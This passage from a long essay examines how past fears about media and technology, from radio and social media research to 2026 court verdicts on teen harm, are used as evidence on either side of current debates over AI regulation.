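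The historian Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown when he set out to write a similar book about child pornography on the internet. He found that the problem was real and worse than he had imagined, so he wrote a book to raise the alarm instead. His case suggests that a skeptic who checks the facts can still change his mind, and that applying the label "moral panic" is not only a matter of taste.

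The term "moral panic" was never meant to imply that the underlying problem is imaginary. Garland writes that the problem may be serious, trivial or invented, and Critcher reports that Cohen held the same view. Cohen also studied denial, in which people refuse to admit that something bad is happening, reinterpret it, or justify it. Garland points out that sociologists therefore have one term for overreaction and another for underreaction, but no established category for a roughly proportionate reaction.

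Cohen tried to address this by speaking of "good" moral panics, about things such as pollution or state crimes, where he thought concern was legitimate. David, Rohloff and colleagues note in *The Idea of Moral Panic* that Critcher would consider the phrase an oxymoron. Critcher has a point, because most people take "panic" to mean an overreaction. Cohen's phrase also makes the verdict depend even more openly on whether the sociologist sympathizes with the people who are alarmed.

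### Orben's cycle

The psychologist Amy Orben applied the idea of a panic to the whole history of media in her 2020 article. She calls the pattern a "Sisyphean cycle", after the figure in Greek myth who had to roll a boulder up a hill forever, and divides it into four stages:

- Panic creation: a new technology takes up more of children's time, and adults connect it with whatever social change already worries them.
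- Political outsourcing: politicians gain attention by opposing the technology but leave it to scientists to find solutions.
- Wheel reinvention: scientists study the new technology without a theory that carries over from earlier ones, so they start again with basic questions.
- No progress and a new panic: results come too slowly to guide policy, and then another technology arrives and attention moves to it.

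Her main complaint is about the third stage. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, and compared some of them to alcoholics. Researchers later asked about addiction to comics, television, video games and social media. According to Orben, they began each time by asking what the technology did to children in general, and asked only later which children it affected, what content mattered, and whether already troubled children sought out the technology. In 1951 one researcher already complained that "we seem to go through the same stages" with every new medium.

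This seems a fair criticism of much psychological research on children, but it applies less to the economists' studies of politics, which did build on earlier work about other media. Gentzkow compared television with radio and suggested why their effects on turnout differed. Durante and colleagues used a method that other researchers had already applied to Indonesian television and Rwandan radio. But these studies came far too late to help anyone decide what to do about television in the 1950s or Mediaset in the 1980s, so Orben's complaint about slowness applies to them too.

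Orben says that a panic usually ends because a newer technology draws people's attention, not because research has reassured them. If so, the end of a panic is not evidence that the medium was harmless. A real harm could plausibly become normalized in the same way. Her argument doesn't require the fears to have been false, and she does not count how many came true.

Her policy advice implies that she does not think the fears are always baseless. She warns that by the time a technology's harmful effects are clear, society may depend on it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. She suggests that a panel of experts could recommend policies before the evidence is complete, while other researchers monitor the results so that governments can correct mistakes. But she considers it extreme to restrict a technology until its makers prove it harmless, because that could block useful inventions.

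Still, her choice of words makes the article easy to cite as a case against worrying. She calls the episodes "panics" throughout, and she writes that seriously harmful technologies "might not yet be invented", which is hard to reconcile with the harm radio did in Nazi Germany and Rwanda. She probably wrote this because her article is mostly about the health and behavior of children and teenagers and does not examine propaganda, elections or voter turnout.

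## Social media: from hope to alarm to rival verdicts, 2010 to 2026

On social media, anyone can publish to everyone else, and software decides which posts each user sees first. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, the year Twitter (now X) started. People first credited these platforms with spreading democracy and later blamed them for damaging it. So, as with television, the first forecasts to fail were hopeful ones.

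In 2009, after Iranians used Twitter to publicize protests over a disputed election, Mark Pfeifle, a former deputy national security adviser to President George W. Bush, proposed Twitter for the Nobel Peace Prize. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee, ran a Facebook page that helped start the Egyptian uprising of January 2011. That year he said the internet was all anyone needed to liberate a society. In a TED talk in December 2015, more than two years after the Egyptian army retook power, he quoted the remark and said he had been wrong.

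American opinion turned against social media in November 2016, when Donald Trump won the presidency and many commentators blamed his victory on false stories shared on Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that such stories had influenced the election, but ten months later said he regretted being dismissive. In 2022 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Atlantic* that social media had weakened the trust, institutions and shared stories that hold a democracy together.

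Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to treat the alarm as a familiar pattern. *Tu crois que c'est vrai?* (Berriche, 2024), a doctoral thesis on French users of Twitter and Facebook, discusses fake news partly under the heading of an "eternal return" of panics about media and technology. Social media can therefore be cited on either side of debates about AI.

### What the early critics predicted

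The critics of 2010 and 2011 disagreed about what would go wrong. In *The New Yorker* in October 2010, Malcolm Gladwell argued that online activism would be weak because the platforms connected people who barely knew one another, and such ties suited small favors better than dangerous protests. He wrote that social media made it easier for activists to express themselves but "harder for that expression to have any impact". It is therefore a mistake to list him among the critics who foresaw how powerful social media would become.

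Evidence from Russia counts against his view. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020) studied the protests that followed the parliamentary election of December 2011. VK, the main Russian social network, spread first among students who happened to attend university in St Petersburg with its founder, and then to their home cities. The researchers compared these cities with the home cities of slightly older and younger students. They estimated that 10 percent more VK users led to 19 percent more protesters, but VK also raised support for the government.

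That second result fits Evgeny Morozov's *The Net Delusion* (2011), which accused enthusiasts of a "stubborn refusal to acknowledge" the downside of online communication. Morozov warned that authoritarian governments would use the internet to spread propaganda, censor opponents and identify dissidents. Many governments have since done all of this, so his warning is among the best founded of the period. But it was mainly about dictatorships, so it would be too generous to credit him with predicting that Americans would come to hate each other's parties.

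Eli Pariser came closer to that fear in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He argued that personalized search results and feeds would show people more and more of what they already liked, without telling them what had been left out. Democracy needs shared facts, he wrote, but people were getting "parallel but separate universes". The book is about filtering, so the fake news stories of 2016 do not confirm it. Researchers have since tested both of his predictions, that people would see mostly agreeable material and that this would damage democracy.

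A more exact warning is much less famous. In 2015 David Madden, a technology entrepreneur living in Myanmar, told employees at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role there that radio had played in Rwanda. Two years later the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, out of the country, after a long campaign of hatred against them on Facebook. The head of a United Nations inquiry said that social media had contributed substantially to the hostility, and Facebook conceded in 2018 that it had not done enough. Nobody has estimated Facebook's share of the violence, as Yanagizawa-Drott did for the Rwandan station RTLM, so Madden's warning remains unproved. But he named the country, the platform and the harm, which none of the better-known critics did.

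### How "misinformation" changed its meaning

A fear is easier to vindicate loosely when the word for the harm has changed. In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) tracked the word "misinformation" in the academic literature. It appeared in the title, abstract or other catalogue data of 118 papers in 2011 and 3,380 in 2023. In the 1950s the word was uncommon and mostly medical, as in a 1956 article on food quackery.

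Between 2011 and 2015, papers that used the word "misinformation" also used words such as "children", "memory" and "recall" unusually often. The largest established group of papers followed the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who studied how a misleading detail in a question can alter what a witness remembers. In that research, "misinformation" meant the misleading detail that the experimenter introduced. After 2016, the word typically appeared with "social media", "pandemic" and "fake news", and it came to mean false statements that circulate among the public and may harm society.

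The growth overstates the amount of research on misinformation, since many papers mention it only in passing. But the new meaning affects the track record. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues note that scholars have applied it to events in ancient Rome and even to the behavior of fish. Anyone who searches the past for warnings about misinformation in this sense will find plenty, though the people who gave them were thinking of heresy, sedition or bad medical advice.

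They also compare the 2020s with the Satanic panic of the 1980s and 1990s, when many Americans believed that secret cults were abusing children. By panic they mean the belief in such conspiracies, which returned with the QAnon movement. The comparison does not imply that researchers who worry about false beliefs are themselves panicking.

How broadly people define "misinformation" can also reverse a finding. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated in *Science* how much popular links on Facebook had reduced Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false had little effect, because few people saw them. Unflagged links that encouraged doubts about vaccines reduced willingness 46 times as much. Nearly 55 million people saw one newspaper story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. The story was accurate, but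 its headline suggested that the vaccine had killed him, which nobody had established. So a warning that *false* stories on Facebook would keep people from getting vaccinated was mostly wrong, while a warning about *misleading* stories was better founded. Charles II's officials had similarly stretched "false news" to cover accurate reports they disliked.

### How many people see false news

Most people see very little "false news", if the term means stories from outlets that regularly make things up. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and examined what these people could have seen during the 2016 campaign. One percent of the people accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to fake news sources, and 0.1 percent did nearly 80 percent of the sharing. On Facebook in 2020, untrustworthy sources made up 2.6 percent of what people in one large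 experiment saw, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

Zuckerberg was therefore right in 2016 that fake news was a small part of what people saw, but it could still have had an effect if a few heavy users influenced others, as radio's keenest listeners did in Rwanda. Berriche found that the French Twitter users who shared false news were no less educated than others, but more political and more hostile to institutions. They also posted so much that they could probably push their side's favorite topics into public debate, though she did not measure whether they had succeeded.

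A study of 208 million American Facebook users found that most sources of misinformation had mainly conservative audiences. The study also bears on the first half of Pariser's forecast. Liberals and conservatives differed in the political news they could have seen, more in what Facebook showed them, and most in what they clicked on or shared. But the separation was greater in posts from Pages and Groups, which people choose to follow, than in posts from friends, whereas Pariser had mostly blamed filters that people did not choose.

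### The experiments of 2020

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes the first of them. In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided consenting users into groups, changed something for one group, and later surveyed everyone about politics.

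| What the researchers changed | For how long | What else changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest posts first, instead of a ranked feed | 3 months | Less time on the platforms. On Facebook, over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources, but uncivil content fell by almost half |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | 3 months | Less than half as much political news, and 30.6% less content from untrustworthy sources. People knew less about the news |
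| Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months | About a third fewer such posts, and less uncivil content |
| Account switched off | 6 weeks, against 1 week for the comparison group | Less political participation, mostly online |
| No political ads | 6 weeks | No detectable change in knowledge, turnout or donations |

None of these changes had a detectable effect on issue polarization (disagreement about policy) or affective polarization (dislike of the other side). The third experiment tests the second half of Pariser's forecast most directly. Most of what users saw came from like-minded sources, though only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from them. Cutting like-minded content by a third changed none of eight measures of political attitudes.

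The first experiment also shows that ending algorithmic ranking, a simple remedy many critics wanted, can backfire. Facebook's unranked feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one.

*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the fourth experiment, which had 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27 percent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. The six-week Facebook group knew less about general news but may also have believed less misinformation. They may also have been less likely to vote for Trump, though this result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Turnout and belief that the election was legitimate barely changed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports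 the fifth experiment, which had 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and found no effects among Democrats or Republicans.

These precise results rule out large effects on the people who took part, but it is less certain how far they apply to others. Facebook invited 10.6 million people to the deactivation study, and roughly one in 530 were included in the main analysis. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. The project's independent observer concluded that "Meta set the agenda", but also called the studies rigorous. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes around the election to reduce untrustworthy news in its ranked feed. The comparison feed therefore probably contained less untrustworthy news than usual.

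The press and Meta drew broader conclusions. Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) makes a general claim about the algorithm in its headline, but the article reports that a different feed "did not significantly alter levels" of polarization during one campaign. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the studies supported the view that there was little evidence that the main features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarization. People who repeat this claim tend to drop the qualifier "alone".

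### Newer experiments on X

Two later experiments found effects where the Meta studies had not. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder posts on X as people read them, so they did not need the platform's permission. During the 2024 campaign, 1,256 volunteers used the extension for ten days. It identified posts that expressed hatred of political opponents or support for undemocratic methods, then moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

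Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers compare it to about three years of change across the United States. Their result does not contradict the Meta researchers' result, because they changed something more specific, and a feed with fewer like-minded posts can still contain plenty of hatred. No one knows whether the effect would last, or whether it would keep growing if the tool ran for a year.

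Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved toward conservative positions on issues such as the criminal investigations of Trump and the war in Ukraine. Users who switched the other way did not move away from them. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. Affective polarization did not change in either group.

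This asymmetry weakens the reassurance that people took from the 2020 results. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, the Meta study of chronological feeds, took the algorithm away from people who had used it for years. If a feed has most of its effect early, removing it later will seem to have no effect even if introducing it had one. But X under Elon Musk differs from Facebook in 2020, so the result from X does not prove that the same thing happened on Facebook.

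### What experiments on individuals leave out

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not measure what social media has done to a society. Suppose that a person's hostility to the other party, *y*, depends on how much that person uses Facebook, *x*, and on how much the whole country uses it, *X*:

*y* = *a* + *b*·*x* + *c*·*X*

Facebook can affect people through their own use and through living in a country where everybody else uses it. The experiments of 2020 changed use for several thousand people but left use in the rest of the country the same for both groups, so comparing the groups could reveal only the effect of a person's own use. They found that this effect was close to zero over a few weeks. They could not measure the effect of everybody else's use, which taking Facebook away from everyone would also remove.

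There are good reasons to think *c* might matter. Politicians write statements so that supporters will share them, and newspapers choose stories that will spread. A man who leaves Facebook for six weeks still votes on those politicians and hears from his sister what she read there. Allcott and colleagues list such "general equilibrium" effects among the limits of their study. Gentzkow, in remarks published by Nordot, said that the experiment was "not the same as asking how the world would have looked" if the platforms had never existed. His earlier study of television came closer to answering that question, because a whole county received television at once.

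The same gap makes it possible to defend almost any claim about society, so *c* needs its own evidence. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, the group least likely to use the internet. This is hard to explain if social media was the main cause. A defender of that view can reply that older people watch television hosts who get their material from Twitter, which may be true but needs evidence.

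### Evidence from towns and countries

Researchers who compare whole places can detect some effects that experiments on individuals miss, and their best evidence concerns violence. Müller and Schwarz (2021) examined more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany over about two years. They measured how often people posted about refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, a right-wing party, and how many people in each municipality used Facebook. In weeks with more such posts, attacks rose most in the municipalities with more users. This relationship largely disappeared during internet and Facebook outages.

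Internet outages serve the same purpose here as hills did in the studies of radio. Hatred of refugees persists when the internet goes down, so if the link between Facebook use and attacks depends on a working connection, being online probably contributes to the attacks. The study is more informative about how quickly hatred led to attacks than about whether Facebook created the hatred. *The New York Times* reported the research in 2018, saying that attacks rose by about 50 percent wherever Facebook use was well above average. That description only compares towns, which could differ in many other ways, and omits the outages that made the argument convincing.

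Bursztyn, Egorov, Enikolopov and Petrova (2019) studied the effect of the social network VK on hate crimes in Russia, using the way it spread from its founder's fellow students. VK led to more ethnic hate crimes in cities where nationalist parties had already been popular, but not elsewhere, a pattern much like that of Nazi radio.

There is little evidence for the popular claim that social media in general elected Trump in 2016. Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz estimated Twitter's effect on American presidential elections by comparing counties where it had happened to gain users early with others. They found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the vote in 2016 and 2020. The study does not cover Facebook, which people usually mean when they blame social media for Trump's first victory.

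Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald, Lewandowsky and Hertwig (2023) reviewed 496 studies from around the world on digital media and democracy. Most studies of political participation and knowledge found benefits, especially in emerging democracies. Most studies of trust in institutions, populism and polarization found harm, especially in established ones. The review therefore supports both the hopes of 2011 and the fears that followed 2016, but for different outcomes in different countries. Most of the studies are correlational, and people who distrust their government may seek out social media, so the number of studies reporting a benefit or harm is weak evidence about causes. It is still good evidence that no single verdict on social media is right about every outcome.

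### Teenagers and the dispute over causes

Public alarm has since moved from elections to children. Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) argues that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in depression and anxiety among teenagers in rich countries since the early 2010s. He cites the timing, the larger rise among girls, and experiments in which young adults who cut down felt better. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* that the book's central claim was "not supported by science". Researchers had looked for large effects, she wrote, and found "no, small and mixed associations". Teenagers who are already unhappy may use social media more.

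Researchers disagree partly about what to average. In 2019 Orben and Andrew Przybylski used surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers to calculate that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt objects that this figure combines television, games and social media, and boys with girls, and that heavy social media use among girls is more strongly linked to depression. His objection to the average is fair, but a stronger correlation still does not show whether the heavy use or the depression came first.

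Experiments on adults suggest small effects. A separate report from the 2020 deactivation study found that people who left Facebook felt better by 0.06 standard deviations, and people who left Instagram by 0.04. But everyone in that study was at least 18, and Haidt's argument depends heavily on *c*. A girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so she might feel worse even if everyone would be happier without the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues found some support for this among American university students. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave TikTok while others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. This suggests that they felt trapped, but it isn't evidence that they were ill.

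### What a verdict or a law shows about causes

Juries and legislators acted before researchers agreed. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind, over a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and concluded that their negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her. The jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

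A jury in New Mexico had ruled against Meta the day before. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who took the two verdicts to mean that "Big Tech's free rein to addict and harm children is over". That may prove right about the law, but the Los Angeles verdict is narrow evidence for Haidt's claim. The jurors had to decide whether the companies' conduct probably contributed to one woman's suffering. It could have done so even if the average teenager is unaffected, so a study that finds almost no average effect cannot show that she was unharmed. Jurors also hear witnesses chosen by each side, whereas a research review is supposed to include even the studies that neither side would choose to present.

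Settlements show even less about causes, because they end a case before anyone decides it. In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states a week into a federal trial in Oakland, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). It agreed to limit how long children can use its apps each day, stop notifications during school hours, and let an independent auditor check the results. Meta will pay the $17 billion over ten years, and its revenue in 2025 alone was $201 billion. It had estimated in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though the Associated Press noted that legal experts thought this unlikely. A company facing that risk has reason to settle whether or not its products cause depression.

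The second Los Angeles trial produced no verdict either. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with two teenagers on 2 November, after jury selection had begun. Meta, TikTok and YouTube had already settled with them. The teenagers said the platforms had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

The largest award of the year came in a later New Mexico case that did not concern mental health. A jury found that Meta had knowingly lied 26 times on subjects that included privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The penalty was $25 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026). The award does not prove that the warnings of 2016 were right, because the finding was about Meta's honesty,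 and a company can lie about how much misinformation it hosts whether or not that misinformation changed any votes.

Trials can still produce evidence, because they force companies to hand over documents and insiders to testify under oath. In Oakland, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar testified that the company put profit ahead of safety when it designed its products. Such testimony is better evidence of what a company knew and wanted than of how many teenagers it harmed.

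Australia's parliament voted in November 2024 to bar children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, and the law took effect on 10 December 2025. More than 140 academics and other specialists had called the idea "too blunt an instrument" in an open letter. In January 2026, Reuters reports, Britain's House of Lords voted 261 to 150 for a similar limit. A legislator can reasonably vote for an age limit while doubting Haidt, if the possible harm from social media seems large and a mistaken limit seems likely to do little damage. The Australian vote therefore reflects how politicians weighed the risk, and citing it as evidence that the risk was real would be circular.

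Orben and the communication scholar J. Nathan Matias have since developed her case for acting on incomplete evidence. According to a University of Cambridge summary, they argue that technology companies withhold data and underfund safety research, then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate them. They propose requiring less evidence before testing a remedy, and even less when a company obstructs research. A government that followed this proposal would still have to find out whether the remedy worked.

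Australia's social media age limit could reveal effects that experiments on single users miss, because it changes use for a whole age group at once. By January 2026 the platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, but that figure does not measure effects on health. Researchers can compare Australian teenagers with those in similar countries that have no age limit. The comparison will be weak if many children get around the age checks, and it will become impossible if the other countries adopt the same limit before researchers have results.

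## How the history of technology fears is cited in AI debates, 2023 to 2026

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had 100 million users within about two months. By the middle of 2023, people on both sides of the AI debate were citing the history of earlier technologies. Some pointed to fears they considered false alarms, such as those about electric light and cheap novels. Others pointed to social media, and later to the printing press, as technologies that had done great damage while people were celebrating them.

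### Citing the fears as false alarms

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that every important new technology, including electric light, cars, radio and the internet, had set off a moral panic. Andreessen has money at stake, as Sousa did. Many of the startups he invests in depend on AI, as Guzman (2023) notes in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*.

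Andreessen conceded that many new technologies had "led to bad outcomes", and that a moral panic therefore doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he named none of these technologies, and he went on to define a moral panic as irrational "by its very nature". On that definition, he needed to show that the alarm about AI is irrational before calling it a moral panic, but he called it one first. Later in the essay, he argued that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, but the history of electric lighting is not evidence for that argument.

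Andreessen referred readers to Pessimists Archive for evidence. The archive is a collection of old clippings, and its editors blame newspapers for the "War of the Worlds" scare. Its stated aim is to record "the history of technophobia and moral panics", and it calls looking back at old fears "the best antidote to fear of the new". Its supporters back it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

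The clippings are useful because they let anyone read a warning in its original words. A Daily Maverick columnist who learned of the archive from Andreessen found the clippings, with their alarmist passages highlighted in yellow, all "amusing in hindsight". But an archive of moral panics contains only warnings that its editors already consider panics, so it can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong.

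The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in Pessimists Archive. David Madden, who warned Facebook about Myanmar in 2015, would be a good candidate. In an endorsement that the archive displays, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered whether warnings of human extinction would join the collection once the current alarm had died down. He was guessing how those warnings would be judged before anyone could know whether they were right.

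### The "tech panic cycle"

Two researchers at the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, turned the pattern into a forecast in May 2023. Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe a "tech panic cycle" with four stages:

- Trusting Beginnings: few people know the technology, and fear stays low until alarmists notice it.
- Rising Panic: activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists spread the fear until it peaks.
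- Deflating Fears: the public starts using the technology and sees that many of the fears are not coming true.
- Moving On: people ridicule the old fears, and the alarmists turn to something newer.

They placed generative AI (software that produces text, images or music) in the "Rising Panic" stage and advised legislators to put on hold any law aimed directly at it.

The timing of the cycle varies so much that it predicts very little, and legislators can't use it to decide how long to wait. Grady and Castro start the cycle for printed books with Gutenberg, whom they place in the wrong century. Books reach the "point of panic" in 1817, when the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge complained about the multitude of books. The panic peaks in the late nineteenth century with newspaper stories about boys who ran away from home after reading dime novels, and is over by 1952, when a newspaper worried that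 British children could not read. The full cycle for printed books therefore took about five hundred years, while generative AI took nine years to get from its beginnings to Rising Panic.

Grady and Castro's account of print also omits the Reformation, the witch-hunting manuals and nearly all sixteenth-century censorship. Francis I threatened printers with death, and Grady and Castro themselves describe politicians censoring films in the 1920s, yet they write that in earlier cases policymakers "were unlikely to do much to regulate and restrict these technologies".

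### Printing presses and elevators

In *Law Proofing the Future* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, 2026), the law professor Gregory Dickinson draws a similar lesson from nearly the opposite history. He calls Gutenberg's press the machine that "launched a thousand laws". He argues that people first marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that protect established companies and lock in early designs. He would rather have judges apply general rules, such as negligence and defamation law, to AI. He allows that new technology often requires some legal innovation, but thinks this usually means clarifying how the old rules apply.

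In his telling, the Catholic Church first hailed print as a "divine art", then turned against it as the Reformation spread. But Leo X both praised and restricted printing in a single decree, issued two years before Luther's theses.

Dickinson's elevator example is more instructive. Early elevators were, in his words, a "genuine peril", because ropes frayed and platforms fell. In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a platform while an assistant cut its rope, and his new brake stopped the fall within inches. A New York department store installed a passenger elevator in 1857, but took it out after shoppers still refused to ride it. Legislators later passed some rules that look silly now. New York barred women from operating elevators before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

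Other laws required safety clutches and automatic doors. People who now laugh at the fear of elevators are picturing machines that have these devices. The fear was reasonable when it began, and the later safety record plausibly reflects averted harm, although Otis built his brake before legislators acted. Dickinson objects to the laws more than to the fears. To show that the laws were a mistake, he would have to compare the accidents they prevented with what they cost, and he gives neither figure.

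### The Ottoman story in AI debates

In November 2023, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, used the Ottoman Empire as a warning against overregulation. *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers* (Hetzner, 2023) quotes him as saying that the Middle East banned the printing press for 200 years. He attributed the ban to calligraphers who feared for their jobs, religious scholars who feared fake versions of the Koran, and advisers to the sultan who wanted to see first how the press affected other societies.

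These reasons closely match current worries about AI. But Schwartz found no good evidence that any sultan banned printing, and without a decree, nobody can know what reasons a sultan gave. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, repeated the story on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*). He said he had assumed that the rulers wanted to protect religious dogma until Al Olama told him about the calligraphers. He then asked whose jobs people were trying to protect by regulating AI.

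LeCun was still using the comparison in June 2026, when the American government was blocking foreigners from using Anthropic's AI models Fable and Mythos 5. According to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026), he likened the block to banning the printing press. Keeping particular products from foreigners is closer to an export control than to a ban on a whole technology. LeCun also accepted restrictions for safety reasons, so his objection was narrower than the comparison suggests.

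### Did recordings cost musicians their jobs?

Sousa's successors in the musicians' union feared that records would put them out of work. Grady and Castro write that by 1942 this fear was "clearly unfounded", because recordings had not replaced live shows, but their own evidence suggests otherwise. They cite a 1942 study of 796 American radio stations in which recordings filled 55.9 percent of music airtime. They treat this as a sign that the public had accepted recorded sound, but it also suggests lost work for musicians who might have played live on the air. Cinemas had stopped needing orchestras once films had sound, and the survival of concerts did little to help those players.

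Grady and Castro add that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s. That is good evidence against the fear that recordings would kill live music, but it doesn't show how many musicians had jobs in 1935. They give no employment figures, so the size of the loss remains unclear. The fear that musicians would lose jobs was probably at least partly right.

The musicians also acted on their fears when their union stopped its members from making records in 1942. After a Senate hearing, the union agreed to end the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro report this and then write that the fears deflated, but fears would naturally deflate once the union had won some compensation.

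Grady and Castro concede that some past concerns were legitimate, and that risks often failed to materialize because "society and markets" had adapted. This is a fair point, but it is hard to reconcile with their advice to legislators. If old harms stayed small because people responded to warnings, the history gives little support for ignoring new ones. They could answer that private bargaining is enough without laws, but supporting that claim would require examining how each harm shrank.

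### Citing the warnings as correct

In early 2023, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They had founded the Center for Humane Technology and helped make *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix film about social media that 100 million people saw. In the talk, they said social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, because software chose what each person saw, and that "humanity lost". They blamed it for information overload, addiction, doom scrolling, the sexualization of children, shorter attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy. They called systems such as ChatGPT the second contact.

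They also proposed three rules of technology:

- A new technology creates a new class of responsibilities.
- If the technology gives people power, it starts a race.
- If nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

Raskin's example of a new responsibility was the right to privacy, which he said Louis Brandeis had to invent, essentially from scratch, after mass-produced cameras came onto the market. But Brandeis and his co-author, Samuel Warren, argued in 1890 that judges could derive this right from existing common law. Dickinson recommends the same method for AI, so the example supports him at least as well as it supports Raskin.

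The evidence for some of the eight harms is better than for others. Experiments on polarization have given mixed results, and nobody has shown that social media broke democracy. In April 2026 the writer Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that "you, as much as anyone, alerted us to the nature of the problem" with social media, in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). Praise this general makes loose vindication easy, because a listener can apply it to whichever of the eight harms seems most obvious.

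In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked what he calls the naive view of information, which holds that more information leads to truth, and truth to wisdom and power. Most of his examples are failed hopes. In 1858 an American magazine wrote that the telegraph had made it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". Barack Obama said in Shanghai in 2009 that freer information makes societies stronger, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to promote understanding.

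Harari's list of naive hopes is a useful correction to compilations that contain only failed fears, but a list of hopes can be just as selective. It includes Ronald Reagan's prediction in June 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control. That is an odd choice, because communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months, though it is doubtful that microchips had much to do with it.

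### Did printing cause the witch hunts?

Harari's main example of harm from print is the persecution of witches. *AI futures* (2026) quotes him calling the witch hunts "a catastrophe caused by the spread of toxic information". According to *Information has no essential link to truth* (2025), he also claims that the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the witch-hunting manual, far outsold Copernicus's book on the motions of the planets.

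The claim about sales is almost certainly right, since Copernicus's book had three editions by 1617 and the *Malleus* had many more. This supports Harari's point that buyers don't reliably choose truth over fantasy. It is weaker evidence about print's effect on science, because a technical astronomy book could change the field through a few dozen readers.

"Caused" is too strong for the witch hunts. The study by Doten-Snitker and her colleagues makes print only one plausible cause among several.

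The well-known critics of print did not predict the witch hunts. So even if Harari were entirely right about what caused the hunts, they would not show that people should have listened to those critics.

### Do false alarms in the past make AI safer?

The argument for dismissing the alarm about AI has roughly these steps:

1. Every important new technology has set off alarm.
2. Nearly all of the alarm was mistaken.
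3. The alarm about AI is the same kind of thing.
4. So the alarm about AI is probably mistaken too.

Suppose that every important technology really does set off alarm. How much should the alarm about AI then change anyone's mind? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

odds of danger after the alarm = odds of danger before × P(alarm if dangerous) / P(alarm if harmless)

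If alarm always occurs, both probabilities on the right are 1, and the odds don't change. Someone who thought AI had a 10 percent chance of doing serious harm before hearing the alarm should still think so afterward. So Andreessen's history, if true, is a good reason to ignore how loudly people are worrying, but not a reason to think AI is safe.

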